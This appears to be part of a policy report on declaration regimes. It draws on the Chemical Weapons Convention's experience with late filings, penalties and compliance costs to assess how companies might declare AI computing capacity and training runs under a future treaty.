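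The fertilizer plants were a minor part of the American case. The United States also accused Burma of hiding a mustard gas program from the 1980s and showed its officials photographs of the site. The officials promised to pass the material to their superiors, and talks stopped after the military coup of February 2021.

The same report certified Iran as non-compliant, partly because it had not declared a riot-control chemical that it had been marketing abroad since 2012. Iran filed ahead of the deadline in 2025, but a punctual declaration can still be incomplete. These are American assessments based partly on secret intelligence, and other governments cannot fully check them.

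### Reminders, help and penalties

The OPCW usually responds to a late declaration with a reminder. It writes to every member each January, follows up by e-mail and telephone, and offers training and help with drafting laws. It also pairs experienced National Authorities with weaker ones. Since 2021 the number of members without a National Authority has fallen from four to one.

The Council does little beyond this. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) deals with late declarations in one sentence, in which the Council "noted" the latest figures. Members can suspend a country's rights, but they first did so in 2021, against Syria, for violations far more serious than late declarations.

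The treaty is stricter about unpaid dues than about missing declarations. A member whose unpaid dues reach two years' contributions loses its vote, unless the other members excuse it, but a member can go two years without filing any declarations and still vote.

National law can penalize companies. Under the American statute of 1998, willfully withholding a required report carries a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and anyone who does so knowingly can also go to prison for up to a year. In Britain, a company that ignores an official request for information can be fined, and a person who knowingly gives false information faces up to two years in prison.

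It is much less clear how often governments use these powers. Britain's 2025 report mentions no penalties or prosecutions. Courts do punish illegal trade. In 2019, a court in Antwerp convicted three Belgian companies over unlicensed exports to Syria of isopropanol, a solvent that is also an ingredient of sarin. But the case concerned export licenses rather than CWC declarations, and isopropanol is not a scheduled chemical.

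### Why one missing AI return would matter more

The chemical regime can tolerate a late declaration from Latvia because chemical production is spread across thousands of sites. Computing power is far more concentrated. Five companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, an average of about 2.1 million H100-equivalents each.

If 49 of 50 companies file their required declarations, the filing rate is 98 percent. But if the missing company is one of the five largest, its declaration would have covered about 14 percent of the world's computing capacity. That is equivalent to 2.1 million H100s, which could in principle complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 hours at 40 percent of their rated speed. An AI body should therefore publish the share of known capacity that companies have declared, as well as the share of companies that filed. It could estimate the missing capacity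 from chip sales.

All five companies are American, so a late national return from the United States could delay most of the information. Letting a National Authority send each company's return as soon as it is ready would reduce that delay. But under the OPCW's rule on partial returns, the government would count as on time after sending the first one, so an AI body should record the date of each company's return.

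With few declarants, officials could telephone every company that owned more than 100,000 chips, and a company of that size could not plausibly claim ignorance of the rules. But experience with data centers so far is discouraging, since nearly 1,400 eligible sites had not filed the EU's energy return by April 2026.

Fines would have to be much larger than those for chemicals. At $2 per chip-hour, a site with 100,000 H100s earns $200,000 an hour, so a $5,000 fine would equal 90 seconds of revenue. A daily fine of 1 percent of the site's rental value would be $48,000 and would rise with the amount of undeclared computing power.

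### Annual, quarterly or event-based filing

A chemical declaration due on 31 March describes activities that may be 15 months old. This matters little for a phosgene plant, which may run for decades, but data centers change much faster. The record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months, and the table uses this rate to compare three possible filing rules.

| Filing rule | Deadline | Oldest information at the deadline | Growth in the record over that time |
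|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | 90 days after the year ends | 15 months | 4.4-fold |
| Quarterly | 30 days after the quarter ends | 4 months | 1.5-fold |
| Event-based | 14 days after the event | 2 weeks | 5 percent |

Suppose a company opens a site with 100,000 H100s on 10 January 2027 and uses it in March for the 29-day training run in the earlier example. Under annual filing, officials would learn about the site and the run at the end of March 2028, when the company might already have replaced the model. Under quarterly filing, they would learn about both by 30 April 2027, a month after the run ended. If the company had to report the opening within 14 days, officials would know about the site by 24 January, five weeks before the run began.

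Annual filing would give companies time to check their figures and let officials compare a full year's chip purchases, electricity use and computing. It would be adequate for information that rarely changes, such as who owns a site.

Quarterly filing quadruples the number of deadlines. If every government had an independent 77 percent chance of meeting each one, matching the on-time rate for declarations of chemical activities in 2024, about 35 percent would meet all four. The real figure would be higher because the same governments tend to be late each time. A weak National Authority might still spend the whole year catching up. Hurried figures would also contain more errors, and officials would have to investigate the resulting mismatches.

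Event-based notices are the quickest, but when none arrives, it is hard to tell whether nothing has happened or the company has not reported it. They can also miss gradual growth. A company that installs 500 chips a week will add 26,000 in a year, yet no single installation may look like an event. The rule would therefore need a numerical trigger, such as a 10 percent increase since the last return. Even then, some notices would be late, as they often are for changes in Schedule 2 production.

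Combining notices with regular reports would avoid most of these problems. Companies would send a notice when they opened a site, expanded it past the trigger or started a large training run. Each quarter they would confirm in a line or two that they had reported every such event, and once a year they would file complete figures. The CWC already combines yearly returns with notices of changes, but the quarterly confirmation would be new. A company that forgot to send a notice and then confirmed that it had reported everything would be making a false statement.

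### Compulsory nil returns

A duty to file nil returns would solve the problem of the 92 governments that filed nothing, since each would have to declare something or state that it had nothing to declare. Even a false nil return would be useful. Inspectors who later found a large data center could show that the government had denied having one, and officials who have to sign a denial may check more carefully first.

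The objection to requiring a declaration from every country is that many small countries would have to report every year that they still had no large data centers. Some would forget, and the list of late filers would fill up with countries that had nothing to declare. A legal duty also doesn't ensure that countries file. Almost every member of the Arms Trade Treaty must report its weapons trade each year, but only 70 of 115 had filed for 2025 when officials counted in 2026.

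An AI treaty could require nil returns only where there was reason to expect a declaration. A government would have to file a return if chipmakers had sold more than, say, 1,000 AI chips to buyers in its territory within the past five years, or if it had declared a site during that period. The same test could apply to companies. It would miss smuggled chips, because sales records don't list them under the right country, so officials would still need to look for undeclared sites.

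### Automatic consequences

If governments have to vote on how to respond to each missing declaration, they will often do nothing, especially when the offender is powerful. An automatic consequence avoids the vote. Precedents include the CWC's rule on unpaid dues and New York's ban on large AI developers that have not filed a disclosure statement.

Penalties that increase with the length of the delay could avoid punishing trivial lateness. The body might publish the names of late filers after 30 days and suspend deliveries of new AI chips to them after 90. Under the same timetable, 11 of the 21 governments that were late with their chemical declarations for 2024 would have been named, and six of those would also have reached the second step: Azerbaijan, Burma, Indonesia, Kuwait, Serbia and Turkmenistan. The other ten would have faced no consequence.

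Penalties for missing a deadline also encourage companies to file incomplete declarations. A company might submit a form with half the fields blank on the last day and correct it months later. A declaration would therefore have to count as unfiled until the National Authority accepted it as complete. This brings back some official discretion, and a government could accept a poor declaration from a domestic company it wanted to help. The international body would need the power to reject such a declaration within a fixed period.

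Penalties could also hurt parties that did nothing wrong. If a government failed to forward returns that its companies had filed properly, a halt in chip deliveries would punish the companies. Shutting down a cloud provider for filing late would be worse, since hospitals and banks may depend on its services. Restrictions on new equipment are safer because they leave existing services running.

Halting chip deliveries would have little effect on a country that made its own chips, as China is trying to do. Making the undeclared site subject to inspection at short notice would be a better consequence for such a country. But inspectors need to know where the site is, and a government that has filed no declarations may not have told them about any of its sites.

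## What declarations cost the firms that make them

The US Commerce Department estimates that American companies spend about 3,700 hours a year on chemical declarations and related questions, and another 12,100 hours on inspections. No international regime for AI declarations exists, so no company has filed one, and estimates of the likely cost have to rely on the chemical figures and on American proposals for computing. The paperwork burden looks small in both industries, but delays, leaked plans and checks on customers could cost firms much more under an AI regime.

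### What a chemical company has to do

A company must first decide whether the rules cover its chemicals. The schedules include whole families of chemicals, some with thousands of members, so officials could not publish a complete list. The *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) from the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, assumes that a chemist with a bachelor's degree can work out the answer. A company that is unsure can ask the bureau for a binding ruling.

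Next, the company gathers its figures, which takes most of the time. A plant site that makes unscheduled organic chemicals (an OCPF) can file a one-page "No Changes" form if its activities are the same as the year before. The bureau estimates that the full declaration takes 5.3 hours and the short form 5.1. The difference is only 12 minutes because the company has to collect the same information for both.

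A company must keep its supporting records for five years and amend its declaration if it finds an error or its plans change. The largest companies file fewer than 75 pages a year, though their supporting records may be ten times as long.

When a site is selected for inspection, its staff also review past declarations, prepare records and a briefing, and decide what to keep out of sight. Brock (2000), in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, told Congress how the first seven American companies had handled their inspections. One moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom that the inspectors would not enter, and another covered the labels on its pipes. The companies believed that they had protected their trade secrets, and none reported any bad publicity.

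The next table gives the official estimates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*.

| Task | Hours each | Number a year | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 return | 10.6 | 2 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 return | 11.9 | 64 | 762 |
| Schedule 3 return | 2.5 | 86 | 215 |
| OCPF return, full | 5.3 | 363 | 1,924 |
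| OCPF return, short forms | 5.1 | 135 | 689 |
| Notice of Schedule 1 trade | Under 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Answer to an official query | 1.7 | 50 | 85 |
| Inspection | 577 | 21 | 12,117 |
| Total | | 725 | 15,815 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) counts 725 "respondents" by adding together 654 filings, 50 queries and 21 inspections, so one company may be counted several times.

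### How reliable the estimates are

The bureau values the 15,815 hours at $893,863, using a federal employee's salary of $56.52 an hour. The hours per form come from a trial with nine companies before the American rules took effect. Only two companies tested the Schedule 3 forms, and only four tested the OCPF forms. Officials calculated the time for Schedules 1 and 2 from the number of pages. The bureau used the same hours per form in 1999, 2016 and 2025, although companies can now file online.

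The inspection figure is even less certain, because the 577 hours come from two practice inspections. At the bureau's hourly rate, those hours would cost about $32,600, but companies that hosted real inspections reported an average cost of $11,928. If their figure is right, returns and inspections together cost about $460,000 a year, roughly half the official total.

The seven companies in Brock's study reported costs of between $6,000 and $107,000, but the auditors did not check these figures. The Commerce Department had not told the companies which costs to include, and they counted different things. One included sales lost when it stopped production for safety reasons, another included a rehearsal, and others counted only labor and travel.

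Both estimates leave out companies that study the rules and conclude that they have nothing to declare. The bureau also excludes returns it sends back as unnecessary. For a small company, working out whether it has to declare may take longer than filling in the form.

### Early forecasts and what followed

Before the Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, opponents predicted that it would place a heavy burden on business. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing that month, the chairman, Jesse Helms, said the treaty would affect at least 3,000 American businesses and perhaps 8,000 (*Chemical Weapons Convention*, 1997). The Clinton administration expected about 2,000. By September 2000, when the rules had been in force for several months, Brock put the number at just over 300.

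The official cost forecast was also too high. The table compares the Bureau of Export Administration's *Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of BXA Regulation* (1999) with later figures, including those for 2015 from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Paperwork Reduction Act Analysis* (2016).

| | Forecast in 1999 | Figures for 2015 | Estimate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns and notices a year | 2,201 | 742 | 654 |
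| Hours spent on returns and queries | 11,656 | 4,036 | 3,698 |
| Inspections a year | 40 | 14 | 21 |
| Average cost of an inspection to the company | $54,172 | $7,218 | $11,928 |

The forecast total cost to industry was $2.54 million a year. Even the higher of the two current estimates is about a third of that, before adjusting for inflation.

Most of the error came from organic chemicals. Officials expected 1,911 companies to file OCPF returns, but the bureau now receives 498 a year. The 1999 rules exempted food ingredients and refinery products, among other things, and officials admitted they did not know how many companies this would exclude. The forecast for inspections was too high partly because the two practice inspections took place at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites. A Schedule 2 inspection can last four or five days, but an OCPF inspection usually takes two.

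The government's costs fell as well. In 1999 the bureau planned to have nine employees and ten contractors process the declarations. It now has three employees for this work. Including the cost of escorting inspectors, it spends about $944,000 a year, slightly more than it estimates the whole industry spends.

### Who bears the burden

Inspected sites bear most of the cost. The 21 inspections account for 77 percent of the official hours, or 55 percent of the cost using companies' own inspection figures. Other chemical production facilities (OCPFs) file three-quarters of the returns, but each of their returns costs about $300 in staff time, compared with about $670 for a Schedule 2 return.

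Traders have less to do than manufacturers, because they have no plants to describe or open to inspectors.

Donald Rumsfeld, a former defense secretary who had also run a pharmaceutical company, told senators in 1997 that the Chemical Weapons Convention would favor large firms. "Big companies seem to get along fine with big government," he said, because they had staff in Washington to deal with regulations that smaller competitors had to handle without such help. This is a reasonable objection to complicated rules, but a cost of $300 a year is unlikely to keep anyone out of the chemical industry. The treaty's thresholds also exempt the smallest producers.

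Nobody knows how many small firms file declarations. In 1999 the bureau could not estimate the number, partly because the American limit for a small chemical company is 500, 750 or 1,000 employees, depending on what the company makes.

Low declaration thresholds can affect small firms more than long forms do. Britain sets no minimum quantity for declaring Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals, and contacts about 350 organizations a year. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero recorded 329 filings in 2025, counting an organization twice if it filed in two categories. Of these, 253 were only for the national totals, and the other 76 were not. American rules would require some of the 253, such as those from large traders, but probably not most of them.

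### Why the chemical associations supported the treaty

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose 193 member companies had more than 90 percent of American capacity for basic chemicals, campaigned for the treaty's ratification. An association of more than 260 mostly small manufacturers of organic chemicals also supported it, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Some small manufacturers, however, testified against the treaty.

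Industry representatives had helped write the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting and inspection rules, including the protections for trade secrets, and had tested them. They also had a commercial reason to want the United States to join. The treaty restricts trade in scheduled chemicals with countries outside it, and the manufacturers' association claimed that staying out would put $600 million in annual sales at risk.

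Opponents disputed that figure. The Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Important Questions Remain* (1997) cited a newer estimate from the same association that put at most $227 million of exports at risk, or 0.38 percent of American chemical exports. Much of the disagreement was about what to count. *Industry, business support CWC*, from the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, describes the larger figure as two-way trade. The association also estimated that up to $426 million of imports were at risk.

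Even on the opponents' figure of $227 million in exports at risk, the chemical industry had a financial reason to support the Chemical Weapons Convention. If companies earned a 5 percent profit on those exports, they would have lost about $11 million a year by staying out. The official forecast of what declarations and inspections would cost them was $2.5 million.

AI companies have no trade incentive to file declarations today. An AI treaty could create one by letting members trade AI chips freely with each other while restricting sales to everyone else. Cloud companies that sell abroad might then prefer filing declarations to losing customers in member countries.

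### What AI declarations might cost

The best official estimate of the cost of a capacity return comes from the energy survey that the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) proposed in November 2026. EIA expects 1,400 data centers to spend a total of 12,200 hours a year on the survey, costing $1,158,268, Voltgrid News reports. That is 8.7 hours and $827 per data center. EIA values an hour at $94.94, much more than the Commerce Department does, so the next table uses EIA's rate throughout.

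The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on AI models and computing clusters would have applied to fewer companies but required more of each. The department estimated that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, and it thought that no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds.

| | Chemical returns, without queries | EIA survey | 2024 AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Proposed | Never in force |
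| Filers or filings | 654 filings | 1,400 data centers | Up to 15 companies |
| Total hours a year | 3,613 | 12,200 | 5,000 |
| Hours for each | 5.5 | 8.7 | At least 333 |
| Total cost at $94.94 an hour | $343,000 | $1.16 million | $475,000 |

A capacity return is cheap because a company already knows how many chips it bought and where it put them, and the figures change only when equipment arrives or leaves. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) reached a similar conclusion about H.R. 3447, a bill that would make companies that produce, sell or transfer advanced AI chips give the Commerce Department information on request. It expected the information to be "readily available" and the cost to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for an expensive mandate on business. The actual cost could therefore be far lower.

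By the earlier calculation, at most 1,500 sites in the world could have held 10,000 H100-equivalents. If each spent 8.7 hours on an annual return, the returns would take about 13,000 hours in total and cost $1.24 million. Notices of new equipment and quarterly confirmations might triple the cost to $3.7 million. A single site with 100,000 H100s, at $2 per chip-hour, earns that much in less than 19 hours.

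Training returns would take longer because the developer has to add up the computation used for pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, often from several teams, and decide which of it the rules include. A fixed form like the one outlined earlier should take much less time than the 333 hours in the 2024 proposal, which also covered open-ended questions about safety tests and the protection of weights. Even 333 hours would cost about $32,000, or 0.02 percent of the $140 million that the example run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost in rented chips.

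Most of the work in a customer return is finding out who owns the provider's customers, which the provider must do before it knows which ones to report. Suppose a provider has 2,000 business customers and takes three hours to trace the ownership of each. The checks would take 6,000 hours and cost about $570,000, even if only five customers end up on the return. Checking only the 40 customers that rented more than 1 million H100-hours in the quarter would take 120 hours and cost about $11,000, but it would miss a large customer that splits its rentals across many small accounts.

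### What the hours leave out

An early leak of a company's plans could cost it more than the paperwork for its declarations. At $30,000 a chip, 100,000 H100s cost $3 billion. If a supplier learned of the project from a leaked declaration and raised its price by 1 percent, the company would pay an extra $30 million. Landowners and power companies could also demand more. Chemical companies face less of this risk because a Schedule 3 forecast gives only a broad range.

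Delay could be even more expensive. If a site with 100,000 H100s had to stand idle for 14 days while officials reviewed its declaration, it would lose $67 million in rent. A rule requiring only 14 days' notice would cost almost nothing, because the company could send the notice while it was still installing the chips. The industry therefore has a much stronger case against having to wait for approval than against having to declare.

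Legal conflicts add lawyers' fees, especially when one country requires a provider to name a customer and another forbids it. Two of the first seven chemical companies to host inspectors hired outside lawyers, even though they faced only one country's law.

Countries could also each write their own form, which would add to the work. Suppose a cloud company has 20 sites in ten countries. With one common form, it would spend 174 hours a year at EIA's rate of 8.7 hours per site. If each country had its own definitions and the company needed 40 hours a year to keep up with each set of rules, it would spend another 400 hours a year on top of the time it took to fill in the forms.

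### Objections and ways to reduce the burden

When the US government published its draft chemical rules in 1999, 18 organizations and individuals sent about 400 comments. None disputed the official estimate of how many companies would have to file. Four objected to having to reconstruct Schedule 2 data back to 1994, before any rule required companies to keep it. The government kept the requirement but excused companies that had never collected the data or had discarded it in the normal course of business. An AI treaty would need a similar exception for old training runs. It should be limited to records from before the treaty, because otherwise a company could avoid declaring a new run by deleting its logs.

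One commenter wanted companies to keep records for three years instead of five. The bureau refused because the government has five years to bring an enforcement case. The industry seems to have accepted the rules, as nobody commented when the bureau asked to renew the forms in 2016 and 2025. The lack of comments is weak evidence that the forms are easy, but companies with strong objections would probably have raised them by now.

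Cloud companies objected more forcefully to the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification, partly on the grounds that it would be expensive. Companies have an interest in making a proposed rule look expensive, but officials can overestimate costs too, as they did in the chemical forecasts.

High thresholds are the most effective answer to objections about cost. If the threshold were 16 H100s instead of 10,000, the maximum total cost of annual returns, at 8.7 hours each, would rise from $1.24 million to about $740 million. The true cost would be far below that maximum, but still much higher than with a threshold of 10,000.

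Whether a firm has to file a declaration also depends on how officials apply the threshold. The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a site with three plants that made 90, 30 and 10 kg of the poisonous gas PFIB. The total of 130 kg is above the 100 kg threshold, but the bureau decided that at least one plant had to exceed the threshold by itself, so the site did not have to file one. This rule spared some companies the paperwork, but it would be a mistake for AI because it would encourage companies to split their chips among several buildings.

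Existing records can also save some work. The bureau found in 2016 that chemical companies already kept most of the necessary records for other purposes, such as environmental rules, but not usually in a form that they could copy into a declaration. The U.S. Code bars chemical declarations that are unnecessary or repeat other required reports. The rule eliminated little reporting because existing reports did not contain what the treaty required, as two government studies had found.

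Negotiators could design AI declarations to fit companies' records better. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could report the number of chip-hours billed to each customer. Officials could then convert these figures into FLOP, using the same assumptions for every provider.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Information is Power* (2026) calls for one standardized, mandatory federal report on data centers' electricity use. A single form would reduce duplication, but companies would also have to report the electricity used for training separately from that used to run finished models. A building's meter cannot distinguish the two, so companies would need extra records or estimates. During its voluntary trials this year, EIA reduced the burden by asking each data center only some of the questions. That approach works for statistics, but a register of chips needs the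 same basic facts from every site.

Reporting in bands would do more to protect companies' secrets than to save them time. The "No Changes" form saves 12 minutes, which suggests that a company would still have to work out its exact total to choose the right band. But a competitor would learn less from a leaked return if it gave a band instead of an exact figure. A company could also skip an update when its capacity grew within the same band, as a phosgene producer can now.
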